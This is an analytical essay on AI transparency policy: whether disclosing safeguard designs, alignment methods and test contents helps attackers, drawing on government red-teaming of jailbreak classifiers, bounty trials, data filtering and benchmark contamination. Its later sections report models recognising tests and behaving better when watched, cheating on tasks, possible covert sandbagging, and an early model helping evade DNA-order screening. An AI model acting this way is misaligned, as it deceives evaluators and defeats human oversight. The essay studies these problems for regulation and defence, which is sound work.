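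When Swire announced the paper on a mailing list for security researchers, Dave Aitel, of the security company Immunity, objected to his comparison of computers with the physical world, replying that the two have little in common. People notice when somebody steals their chair, he said, but they may not know when somebody hacks them. This matters for AI because a developer can change a defence in response to an attack only if it notices the attack. A company has logs of every conversation with a model it runs itself, though it may overlook the successful attacks in them. If it publishes the model's weights, it has no logs of what other people do with their copies.

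### Whether AI resembles software

AI researchers had the same argument in February 2019. OpenAI held back the largest versions of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. It called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security for telling a software maker about a flaw before telling the public. Critics also borrowed arguments from computer security, saying that malicious people could easily build such a model themselves and that defenders needed one to study.

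In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) thought researchers had been too quick to compare publishing AI research with publishing software flaws. Publishing a software flaw often helps defenders because attackers would probably have found it anyway, and the maker can write a patch within weeks that removes the flaw completely and reaches users automatically. Many misuses of AI exploit weaknesses that nobody can patch. In one case, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, which worked because people recognise each other by voice, a habit too useful to give up. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research with a risk of misuse would reduce security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

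They were writing about research that anyone could use to build a harmful system. Company safeguards differ because a developer that runs its own model can change its classifier for every customer at once, much as a website's owner can repair a flaw in its code. The point about unpatchable weaknesses is less persuasive for these models. It applies fully to a model whose weights the developer has published, because the developer can't repair the copies that other people hold.

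Shevlane and Dafoe also point out that defensive knowledge can help attackers, more easily in some cases than in others. The researchers who built Grover, a model that writes fake news articles, also built a detector for them. When they used the detector to screen Grover's output, the articles that got through were harder to detect than unscreened ones, unless the detector could train on many of them. Shevlane and Dafoe took this as a reason not to make the detector freely available. An attacker could use a stolen misuse classifier in the same way.

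Shevlane and Dafoe also asked which attackers benefit from publication. Experts may discover a fact on their own, and beginners may not be able to use it, so publication helps people in between the most. Shevlane and Dafoe called this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone", and it depends on the kind of material. An account of a classifier's design would mainly help skilled attackers who had not yet worked it out. A working prompt that defeats the classifier would help almost anyone, since using it takes no skill. This is a good reason to treat descriptions and working material differently, even when both concern the same weakness.

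Their framework covers only the security benefits of openness. It leaves out all others, including the scrutiny that lets outsiders hold a laboratory to account. A finding that publication helps attackers slightly would therefore not settle whether a developer should publish.

### What happened when people attacked real safeguards

Anthropic and OpenAI have let the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the British AI Security Institute (AISI) attack their systems. On 12 September 2025, Anthropic described this work in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, and OpenAI described it in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI*. Anthropic has also paid members of the public to attack its classifiers in two trials, and it published the results in early 2025. The table compares these tests.

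| Who attacked what | What they had | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI and AISI: Anthropic's classifiers | Prototypes, design documents, known weaknesses, detailed content rules, live classifier scores | About a year of repeated tests | Several universal jailbreaks and other weaknesses |
| AISI: OpenAI's biological safeguards | Prototypes, internal policy, the safety monitor's reasoning, account bans switched off | May to August 2025 | More than a dozen vulnerability reports |
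| 183 bounty hunters: an early version of Anthropic's classifiers | Ten forbidden questions | Two months, over 3,000 hours | No universal jailbreak |
| 339 members of the public: a later version | Eight forbidden questions and a published paper on the design | One week, about 3,700 hours | Four people got through all eight questions, one with a universal jailbreak |

Both companies believe that inside knowledge made the government testers more effective. Anthropic says its documents let the testers aim at the most promising areas "rather than searching blindly for weaknesses". It also gave them models with different levels of protection, from none to full, so that they could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then adapt it to stronger defences. The live scores probably helped too, because they showed the testers whether a failed attempt had come close, while an ordinary user learns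 only whether a request passed.

OpenAI is more explicit about the difference from a real attack, saying its testers found some failures that malicious users would have much more trouble finding without the same access and expertise. AISI considered the safeguards substantially stronger by the end. It was still possible to find a universal jailbreak, but doing so took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings, so a real attacker would probably have lost the account before finishing.

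The two governments have confirmed parts of this. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* says its evaluations benefited from "non-public tooling and safeguard details". *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), from NIST, the American standards agency that houses CAISI, says the work led to concrete security improvements. But the details come from the companies, which have an interest in concluding that their safeguards fail mainly against people with privileged access.

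It is also hard to tell how much of the testers' success came from knowing how the safeguards were designed. They had unprotected models to practise on and, at OpenAI, no fear of a ban. They also had specialists in biology and in attacking AI systems, and regular contact with the companies' engineers, which at Anthropic was sometimes daily. A criminal who stole the design documents would have the knowledge but none of these other advantages. The tests therefore support the claim that design details make attacks easier when combined with a good deal of other help, but they don't show that the details alone would have been enough.

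The bounty trials point the other way, but they aren't conclusive either. In the one-week trial, anybody could read Anthropic's paper on how it built the classifiers, and only one of the 339 participants found a universal jailbreak. This suggests that knowing a classifier's general design doesn't make it easy to defeat, but we can't tell whether the paper helped, because nobody ran the same trial without it. The two-month trial had a better result, but that doesn't show that secrecy worked, because the early version it tested was much stricter and refused too many harmless requests to be practical. Anthropic sees bounties and specialist testing as complementary, since bounties produce many varied reports from a wide range of people, while specialist teams find subtler weaknesses.

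A fairer test would give two equally skilled groups the same safeguard, models and rules about bans, but give only one group the design documents. None of the four trials made this comparison. If the informed group needed 40 hours to find its first universal jailbreak and the other needed 50, publishing the documents would give attackers little help. If the other group needed 500, the documents would be worth protecting. To find out which details matter, the testers could then repeat the comparison with error rates broken down by topic or with live scores. Government institutes could do this more easily than most, since they already have the staff and, in these cases, the access.

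The speed of repair also varied widely, which matters because of Swire's last factor. In July 2025, CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI used early access to learn how the system fitted together, then attacked the released version. It found two new vulnerabilities that could have let an attacker take over the user's session, and the full attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. The biological safeguards, however, needed months of repeated rounds of testing and strengthening. Anthropic rebuilt part of its safeguard system after one universal jailbreak, because blocking only that attack would have left similar ones open. Early publication would do far more harm in cases like these than in one where the developer can finish the repair by the next day.

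### A safeguard that publicity hardly weakens

The safeguards in these trials are all meant to stop a capable model from using what it knows. Training-data filtering is meant to keep the model from learning harmful material, so knowing about the filter helps an attacker much less. An attacker who reads that a developer removed material on cyberattacks still has to supply the missing knowledge.

Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, provides an unusually well-documented example. It released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and published the weights in November. During training, Moonshot had noticed that the model was getting steadily better at exploiting software flaws, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the company traced this to security material in the general data and security tasks in the later reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both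 and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

To measure the effect, Moonshot then gave the model recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel, and counted how often it produced a working attack within three attempts. A version trained without the removals solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%.

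The filter doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But without it, the score would have risen by 57.2 points from one model to the next, and the filter prevented only a sixth of that rise. Moonshot defended the release by saying that K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months, and that open models also help defenders, for instance by checking old code that rarely gets a security review.

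Later tests by AISI show how much ability remained. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared the two models on simulated company networks. Mythos 5 came out in June 2026, and Anthropic restricts who can use it. K3.1 Pro did about as well on three of the networks, and neither model completed the hardest one. The lag of a few months roughly matches what Moonshot said. K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks, and the testers didn't have to modify or trick it. Martin (2026) reports in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that each successful attack cost about $42.

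An attacker who had never heard of Moonshot's filter could therefore have used the model in the same way as one who had read about it. A safeguard can be safe to disclose without being effective, so a regulator needs to ask about both. Moonshot's disclosure was useful because it included the two scores. If the company had said only that it removed hacking material from the training data, readers might have wrongly assumed that the model was no longer much good at hacking. Maier suggests that other developers could report the same comparison.

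Publishing the scores gave attackers some help, because criminals can infer from a figure of 81% that the model is worth downloading, although they could have learned this by trying it. Knowing which subjects a developer removed from the training data might also help someone choose what to put back. The Frontier Model Forum warns that further training can undo filtering, and anyone with the weights can train the model further. The list of removed documents would make this easier. A general description of the filter gives attackers little help, because people who want a model to write attacks will soon discover where it fails.

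Filtering doesn't fit neatly into Swire's model. It is very hard to change, and impossible once the weights are public, which should favour secrecy. But secrecy achieves little if knowing the secret doesn't help anyone attack. It makes sense to ask what an attacker would do with a detail before asking how long a developer could keep it hidden.

### Telling a regulator and telling the public

Attackers can get any detail a developer publishes, but they get one reported confidentially to a regulator only if it leaks or an official misuses it. Evidence that a detail would help an attacker is therefore a direct argument against publishing it, but only an indirect one against reporting it confidentially. In the government tests, the closest comparison to confidential reporting, the companies handed over nearly everything and ended up with better safeguards.

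However, AISI had people who could turn a design document into an attack and tell the company about the weakness before criminals found it. An official who only files the document creates another copy without making anyone safer. The test results are good evidence for giving details to a regulator that has skilled testers or works with some, but weaker evidence for sending the same documents to every agency that asks, or to competitors, who would have less reason to report what they found.

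What the companies chose to publish gives some indication of what is safe to disclose. In September 2025, both publicly described, in general terms, the kinds of weakness that the government testers had found. Anthropic even mentioned a recent universal jailbreak that it was still using to improve its safeguards. Neither company published the working prompts, internal content rules or design documents that it had shared with the testers. They apparently thought a general description of a weakness would not help attackers much, even if the weakness might not be fully fixed. They could be wrong, but a mistake would have hurt them more than it would hurt most advocates of publication.

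A developer can delay publishing details of a weakness rather than release them immediately or keep them secret permanently. Computer security researchers commonly tell the software maker first and the public about a month later, when a patch is ready. An AI developer could likewise report an unrepaired weakness to a regulator immediately and publish a description after fixing it. A fixed delay of a month would be too short for a weakness that takes months of retraining to remove, and longer than necessary for one that takes a day. The developer of a model with public weights can't repair every copy, however long it waits, but a delay can still give other people time to prepare, for example by patching the software that the model has learned to attack.

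## Whether the spread of alignment techniques does harm or good

Learning how a developer aligned a model mainly helps someone train another model, whereas learning how a classifier works may help them get past it. If the new model behaves better, the public benefits. But it will probably also be more useful and easier to sell, which helps a competitor and may give a careless company a more capable product. For this reason, Kolt and colleagues left open whether competitors should see alignment techniques.

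### InstructGPT

The classic evidence that alignment makes a model more useful is OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022). The researchers started with GPT-3, which was good at continuing a text but often ignored what the user wanted. Using example answers and rankings from about 40 contractors, they applied supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning from human feedback to produce InstructGPT. The fine-tuning, the reward model and the reinforcement learning each used between 13,000 and 33,000 prompts, which is very little data for a language model.

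Contractors preferred answers from a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion weights to those from GPT-3, which has 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, they preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of good answers. Other contractors, who had produced none of the training data, had similar preferences. The last stage of InstructGPT's training took less than 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3.

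People liked the small InstructGPT model because it did what they asked, and nearly half of the prompts were requests for a piece of writing. Their preference doesn't mean that it knew more than the large model. For a company with customers, though, doing what people asked was worth more than a hundredfold increase in size.

The effects on safety were more mixed. InstructGPT made up facts about half as often as GPT-3 in tasks such as summarising a text, and wrote about 25% less toxic material when told to be respectful. When told to be as biased as possible, it was more toxic than GPT-3. It also usually followed harmful instructions, because OpenAI had not yet trained it to refuse them. Ouyang and colleagues warned that making models better at following instructions also makes them easier to misuse, but noted that developers could use the same training to teach models to refuse.

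The InstructGPT researchers also discussed the "alignment tax", which is the performance a developer loses by aligning a model. InstructGPT at first did worse than GPT-3 on some standard tests, but the researchers recovered most of the loss by mixing some ordinary text prediction into the training. They welcomed this because developers might not adopt a technique with a high tax. Developers will adopt a profitable technique without a law requiring it. However, a developer that adopts this one for profit gets a more helpful model, which will refuse harmful requests only if the developer also chooses to train it to.

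### How post-training has grown

Post-training is the training a model receives after pretraining, the initial stage in which it learns to predict text. Post-training now includes much more than alignment, and its cost has risen sharply, as the table shows.

| Model | Post-training compared with pretraining |
|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | Under 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | About 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (2025) | Over 10% |
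| Composer 1.5 (2026) | Over 100% |

The two DeepSeek figures come from the Chinese company's own reports, *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) and *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025). The last figure comes from Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5*, which describes a coding model. The companies did not all measure cost in the same way, and a specialised coding model may need unusually heavy post-training. Still, DeepSeek's figure rose about fiftyfold in a year. SemiAnalysis, an industry analysis firm, attributes 18 months of improvement in OpenAI's models to post-training alone, since OpenAI kept using the same pretrained model. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that the best share of computation for reinforcement learning rose with model size, from about 20% to about 28%, although even the largest model tested was very small by commercial standards.

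Developers use most of this computation to teach models to reason, write code and use tools. This training can be harder to separate from alignment in a report to a regulator when developers do both together. DeepSeek trained V3.2 in reasoning, tool use and human alignment in one stage, partly because a model trained in several stages tends to forget what it learned earlier.

In this training method, the model writes several answers to a question and each gets a score. Training then makes answers that scored above the group's average more likely and answers below it less likely. If four answers score 1, 1, 0 and 0, the average is 0.5, so the first two count as +0.5 and the others as −0.5. The calculation is the same whether the score rewards a correct proof or a polite refusal.

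The difference is in how DeepSeek scores the model's answers. For reasoning and tool use, fixed rules mainly check the outcome. For general requests, a reward model grades each answer against a rubric written for that prompt. A developer could therefore show someone its rubrics for dangerous requests without revealing how it taught the model to program, even though the model learned both at once. A description of the training algorithm would cover both kinds of training.

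### What developers publish and withhold

OpenAI put its Model Spec in the public domain in 2025, and Anthropic did the same with Claude's new constitution in January 2026, so anyone can reuse either document. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as "an interface, not an implementation", written mainly for people. The Spec leaves out the exact training recipe and some of the finer distinctions in OpenAI's internal policies. Anthropic wrote its constitution primarily for Claude, which uses it to produce training material, including sample conversations, good answers and rankings of possible answers. Anthropic also has more specific guidelines on subjects such as medical advice and jailbreaks.

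Neither document includes the reward models, practice tasks or data mixture used to train models to follow it. A competitor who reads them learns how the companies want their models to behave, but only a little about how they train them to do so.

DeepSeek does nearly the opposite. It published the equations for its reinforcement learning, several corrections that kept the training stable, and the model's weights. It also said it had generated more than 1,800 practice environments and 85,000 prompts to train the model to use tools. But when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, looked for behaviour specifications in November 2025, it found no detailed one for DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Z.ai or Alibaba (*Indicator Behavior Specification Transparency*, 2025). The EU Code now requires its signatories, including Google and xAI, to give the AI Office a specification.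 GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* describes this as formalising what OpenAI and Anthropic already did.

Companies that publish their models' weights can still be secretive about everything else. Wan and colleagues gave DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba an average of only 30 out of 100 for transparency, although all three release weights. Companies guard their data most consistently. Cursor, for instance, published its training recipe for Composer 2 and reused it for Composer 2.5, but kept its additional training data private, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*.

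Outsiders can use a published specification to check a company's work. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers by having another model judge whether their answers followed the written rules. Claude 3.7 Sonnet complied with Anthropic's constitution 84% of the time on average, and GPT-4.1 with OpenAI's Model Spec 79% of the time. GPT-4.1 did worse on some important rules, such as avoiding political manipulation. For these scores, the judge came from the same company as the model, so it may have misread the rules in the same way. But nobody could have run the test on a company whose rules were secret. OpenAI has since released its own test scenarios, which are meant to cover as much of the Model Spec as possible.

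### Sharing between developers

Developers could also tell each other how they align their models. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists this among the ways competitors could cooperate. He expects it to help effective techniques spread quickly, save companies from repeating each other's work, and raise the minimum standard across the industry. It could also reduce the pressure to neglect safety to release a model first, since a company that can adopt a working method loses less time by being careful.

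The Frontier Model Forum runs the main existing arrangement for sharing safety information. Its members signed an agreement in March 2025, after their experts and lawyers spent a year working out what it should cover (*FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*). The members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (Frontier Model Forum, 2026) lists three kinds of information they share: weaknesses such as jailbreaks, threats such as attempts to steal a model, and dangerous capabilities.

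Alignment methods are not on this list. If a member learns from the others that a certain trick defeats refusal training, the agreement lets it create training examples to fix the problem in its own model. But it might not learn how another member trained a model that resists the trick. Members may have shared some alignment methods anyway, since the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* mentions "enhanced safety protocols" among the things they have shared. The Forum says the exchange has led to concrete improvements, but it has published few details that would let others judge their size.

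Members may use what they learn only for safety and security. This rule is workable for a list of jailbreaks, which has few other uses. It would be much harder to apply to an alignment technique, because a company that used one to make its model safer would almost inevitably make the model more pleasant to use too.

### Competition law and trade secrets

American competition law is one reason for the Forum's caution. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually condemn agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output without asking whether the agreement did any good. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

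Felstead thinks most safety cooperation would probably survive the rule of reason. Sharing related business information, such as planned release dates and prices, is riskier because it could help companies avoid competing with each other. Even access to an unreleased model might let a competitor infer this information. A court would probably weigh the benefits if two developers exchanged a method for preventing deception. But if they also promised not to release any model until it had been trained with that method, the promise could look like a restriction of output, much as Felstead believes an agreement to pause development would.

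Uncertainty about antitrust law may deter companies from cooperating even if they would win in court. Federal agencies, state attorneys general and private claimants can all sue, and private claimants bring most cases. The federal agencies' joint guidance on cooperation between competitors, issued in 2000, has not represented their position since 2024, and Anthropic asked for new guidance that year. New guidance would tell companies how officials interpret the law but would not stop private claimants from suing, so Felstead reasonably considers legislation the more durable answer. He suggests extending a 1993 law that already gives some protection to joint research.

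However, legal protection would not make companies want to share. The company with the best alignment techniques would give away more than it received, and the InstructGPT result suggests how valuable those techniques can be. Kolt and colleagues' reciprocity rule only partly solves this, because a company could qualify by contributing a much less valuable method. The Frontier Model Forum warns that members stop sharing when they fear a competitive disadvantage, or when taking part might oblige them to file a report with a regulator.

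### What rivals and bad actors could do with a technique

The case against wider disclosure rests on three arguments, which are not equally convincing. One is that a detailed account of alignment shows how a developer made its model more capable, which is true of some details. DeepSeek gave three reasons why open models lagged behind closed ones: an inefficient design for handling long texts, too little computation for post-training, and weakness at following instructions and handling unfamiliar tasks when using tools. A rival's account of its alignment training could help a good deal with the last problem, especially if it explained how to generate practice tasks, though it would not provide more computation.

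In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the best open-weight model 6 to 7 months behind the closed models in cyber capabilities. Chips, data and experience must account for some of that gap, so followers who knew the leaders' alignment techniques would probably narrow it by less than half a year. That could still matter if defenders needed those months to repair software before attackers had an equally capable model.

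Another worry is that techniques will reach developers with weaker safeguards. They will, but those safeguards are often weak for reasons other than ignorance. Ouyang and colleagues published a method in 2022 that developers could use to train models to refuse requests, yet four years later Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of the hacking tasks that British government testers gave it. This weakens the argument for sharing as much as the argument against it, because a technique makes a model safer only if the developer wants to use it for that purpose. Sharing seems most valuable for problems that careful developers have not yet solved, such as how to stop a model from hiding its reasoning.

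The last worry is that someone will use alignment techniques to make a model serve harmful aims, which the techniques do allow. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that InstructGPT had learned the preferences of its contractors and of the researchers who instructed them, not those of humanity. A criminal group could therefore hire its own contractors to train a model toward its aims, or a government could require a developer to change the instructions its contractors follow.

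But these people have little need for a frontier developer's secrets. They can download a capable model, follow published equations, and remove many of its refusals with a few dozen examples. Sometimes they don't even need to train the model. In July 2025, someone changed the system prompt of xAI's Grok without authorisation, and it began making frequent antisemitic comments, according to GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*. The danger would grow if a developer found a much more reliable way to make a model pursue the aims it is given over weeks of independent work. Such a method would greatly improve safety when used by an honest developer, but it would be just as useful to a dishonest one.

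### Which details carry the danger

A published specification helps competitors a little, particularly Anthropic's constitution, since a rival could have its own model generate training material from the text, as Claude does. But the rival would also be copying Anthropic's safety priorities unless it edited them out. Both companies considered the risk small enough to give the documents away. Measured performance, such as how often a model breaks its rules, shows how well the training worked but not how to reproduce it.

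The design level needs dividing, because some of the information in it concerns safety almost entirely and some concerns mostly capability. Reports of failures are the safest to share. A warning about training against chains of thought, for example, helps other companies avoid the mistake without making anyone's product more attractive to customers. Rubrics for judging answers to dangerous requests have much the same advantage, although attackers could study them for gaps. The mixture of training data, the order of the training stages and the methods for building practice environments may help a regulator understand why a model misbehaves, but a competitor could use them to build a more capable model and ignore the safety lessons.

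The working artefacts carry the most risk. A rival could use them to train a competing product, and they could also be used to train a harmful model. In principle, someone could take a reward model that has learned to give harmful answers low scores, flip the sign of those scores, and use it to train a model to give the answers its developer wanted to prevent.

Kolt and colleagues' scheme would be easier to run if developers sent competitors the specifications, performance figures, failures and safety rubrics, and sent the rest of the design only to the government. Developers would still have to decide who should receive some details, and they would usually have a commercial interest in sending them only to the government. An official who had both versions could at least see what a developer had withheld from its competitors and ask whether it was really about capability.

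## Whether sharing tests and their results spoils them

An alignment technique works just as well after a competitor has read about it, but a test may stop working once its questions are published. If the questions get into a model's training data, the model can answer from memory, and the score no longer measures ability. Besides the questions, an evaluator can disclose the scoring method, the scores, and transcripts of what the model wrote. A transcript of a biological or cyber test may contain instructions for doing harm. A scoring method is less sensitive as long as it doesn't contain the answers, though a developer could train a model to game it. Publishing the scores doesn't spoil the test, but it can show criminals which model is worth using, as Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking scores could.

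### How a coding test lost its value

Contamination is an overlap between a model's training data and the questions used to test it. *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?* (Fu, Uzuner and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a significant concern because it inflates scores. An unusually well-documented case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems that OpenAI published in August 2024. Each problem is a real fault from one of 12 public Python projects. The model receives the code and a description of the fault, and it passes if its repair gets through a set of hidden checks.

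OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on this coding benchmark. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from different companies over 15 turns per problem to find out what they remembered. Each could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the wording for some problems. In one case, Gemini 3 Flash did so from the problem's ID alone. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter that the description never mentioned, and the model's chain of thought showed that it remembered which version of the software had introduced the parameter.

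The test had lasted about 18 months, but we can't infer from this how quickly publication spoils a test, because the faults and their repairs were already public when OpenAI collected them. Models could have memorised them even if OpenAI had kept its selection secret, since secrecy protects a test only if its contents are new.

The same investigation found a different problem that secrecy would have made worse. OpenAI examined 138 problems that an earlier model often failed and found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). Some of the hidden checks rejected working repairs because they required a function name that the description didn't give. If a model with no inside knowledge couldn't solve any of the 82, its highest possible score would be about 84%, and the best model had already reached 80.9%. Three engineers had reviewed every problem before publication and missed these flaws. OpenAI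 recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, but later estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken too. A regulator who receives a score from a secret test can't tell whether the test has similar faults unless someone independent has seen the questions and the scoring method.

### When a spoiled test makes a model look safe

A model that has trained on the questions in a test for dangerous knowledge usually looks more dangerous than it is, so a regulator who trusts the score will be too cautious. With tests of refusals and good behaviour, the model looks safer than it is. A developer that knows the requests in a refusal test can train its model to refuse exactly those, and the model may still answer reworded versions. This can happen without cheating, because developers ought to fix the failures that a test reveals, but afterwards the same test is a poor guide to whether the fix works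 in other cases.

The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) by SecureBio, an independent evaluator, describes a test of whether the model would help someone get an order for dangerous DNA past DNA makers' checks. With OpenAI's biological classifiers switched off, an early version refused only 2.1% of the requests. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated version a week later that refused all of them. The fix may well be general, since earlier models had also refused every request. But rerunning the same test after OpenAI had learned the result gives only weak evidence of this, and a new set of requests would give much better evidence.

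A report should explain how each test relates to the model's training. Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI amended the document to clarify which alignment tests it had built after training and how training was related to its honeypot test, which gives a model a tempting opportunity to misbehave. OpenAI added that observing no failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

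### When the model recognises the test

Models can also spoil a test by recognising it, because they may then behave differently than they would in real use. Nolan (2025), in *‘I think you’re testing me’*, reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often realised when researchers were testing it. Recognition has become more common since. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) lists among its main findings that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, writes that the older model was already highly aware, sometimes without putting it into words, and expects later versions always to know when they are being tested unless OpenAI changes course.

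Anthropic judged from readings of Mythos 5.2's internal activity that recognition of a test had influenced a real choice in 43% of its automated audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) finds the wording of this result confusing and objects that Anthropic says little or nothing about whether the model behaved better or worse as a result. A regulator needs to know this because the audits could be making the model look either safer or less safe than it is.

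OpenAI has measured how telling a model about a test affects its behavior. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in tests and in comparable real work. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did. According to SEIKOURI's *AI Safety Scores Measure the Exam, Not the Agent*, GPT-6.1 Sol succeeded 92% of the time when told that the test was about respecting warnings, and 18% of the time when told that the same test was about resisting prompt injection (hidden instructions in material that a model reads).

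Other models may need less of a hint. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) told Claude Fable 5.2 that its task belonged to a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour, and its cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment used a single task and took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

These results give evaluators a reason to keep the purpose and appearance of a behavioural test out of public documents, where a later model could learn them. But secrecy can only delay recognition, because models often work out that a situation is artificial without having read about it. SEIKOURI reports that OpenAI has observed that a setting that looked real to one generation of models can look staged to the next. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes methods the company uses alongside fixed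 tests, including monitoring during training and real use, simulated deployment, and adversarial audits. Records of real use are less vulnerable to recognition because the model is not being tested, though they contain few examples of rare situations.

A model that recognised a test of dangerous capabilities might also do badly on purpose, which is known as sandbagging. Transformer, a news site about AI, reported that OpenAI wrote in GPT-6 Astra's system card that it "would likely be unable to catch" covert sandbagging. Keeping the questions secret would not solve this, because a model can recognise a question about making a weapon even if it has never seen that question before.

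### Transcripts that are dangerous in themselves

SecureBio also ran its DNA test on a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without biological safeguards, which scored 69.8%. That score is much safer to publish than a transcript of a successful attempt, from which an attacker would learn the method.

Removing the name of the pathogen would not always make such a transcript safe. SecureBio found that the early version with its classifiers off sometimes replaced the dangerous DNA sequence with a harmless one, then kept helping with ways to evade the checks. Somebody could apply the same advice to a dangerous sequence, but an editor who looked only for hazardous sequences would find none.

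The danger of sharing a cyberattack test depends on the age of the flaws it uses. A working attack on an old version of a browser does little harm once people have updated it. But old flaws may appear in a model's training data, so to avoid contamination, OpenAI built a version of ExploitBench for GPT-6 Astra from flaws of the previous three months. Many users may not have patched flaws that recent, which makes the test's transcripts more useful to criminals.

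### Reporting results with and without safeguards

Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, argue for telling regulators more about tests, although these dangers could justify telling them very little. They want developers to test both a version of the model that refuses nothing and the version that customers get. Results for the unprotected version estimate what someone could do after defeating the safeguards, retraining the model or stealing its weights, while results for the protected version show how well the safeguards work.

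As in the Mythos 5.1 tests, the two results show how much depends on the safeguards only when read together. Bowen and colleagues describe how the right decision varies with the combination of results.

| | Model reliably refuses dangerous requests | Model often complies |
|---|---|---|
| No dangerous capabilities found without safeguards | Probably safe to release, even with public weights | May be safe to release, but needs better safeguards before a more capable model |
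| Dangerous capabilities found without safeguards | May be safe through the company's own service, if the weights are secure | Not safe to release in any form until safeguards improve |

In a survey of company practice, only OpenAI's report on its o1 model gave detailed results both with and without safeguards. Anthropic tested a "low-refusal" version without saying how often it refused, and reported no results with safeguards on. For Gemini 1.5, Google reported results with safeguards on but none without, and said that refusals had become more frequent without giving a rate. Meta published one sentence on weapons risks, which didn't specify the version tested. DeepSeek-V3's documentation contained no safety evaluation. Outside evaluators also worked mainly with versions that had safeguards on. Practice has since improved, at least at Anthropic, which published both sets of results for Mythos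 5.1, and the final EU Code requires the comparison.

Bowen and colleagues also ran a small experiment on four public models. They had no access to unprotected models, so they estimated what the four knew by asking about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions, worded mildly enough that the models almost never refused. They then had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open-ended requests, kept the 39 that a safety classifier labelled unsafe, and counted how often the models complied.

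| Model | Correct answers | Compliance with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% |

o1 and GPT-4o look equally risky if judged only by knowledge, and o1 looks no riskier than Gemini if judged only by compliance. If a regulator considered anything above 60% on the chemistry questions dangerous, GPT-4o would need stronger safeguards before any release, while o1 might be acceptable through OpenAI's own service. If the limit were 80%, all four models might be acceptable. Bowen and colleagues say these numbers are only an illustration. A compliance rate of 10–15% on 39 requests means four to six answers, and the chemistry questions came from an existing collection that the models could have seen in training.

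One objection is that a safety case needs only one convincing argument, so a developer that has shown its model to be harmless need not also test its refusals. The reply is that weak refusals in a harmless model are a warning about the next model. This is persuasive for a regulator who will oversee a series of models, but less so for one deciding on a single release. Another objection is that tests may miss capabilities that a better method would draw out. The recommended response is to treat every result as a minimum and leave a margin for error, which is sensible but doesn't tell a regulator how large the margin should be.

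An unprotected version of a model, made for testing, would be dangerous if someone stole it. Bowen and colleagues would restrict access to it and secure it well. Many developers already make helpful-only versions for research, so for them a reporting rule would add little risk. Bowen and colleagues concede that their proposal concerns misuse, and that capability tests are less informative about a model that deceives its developer.

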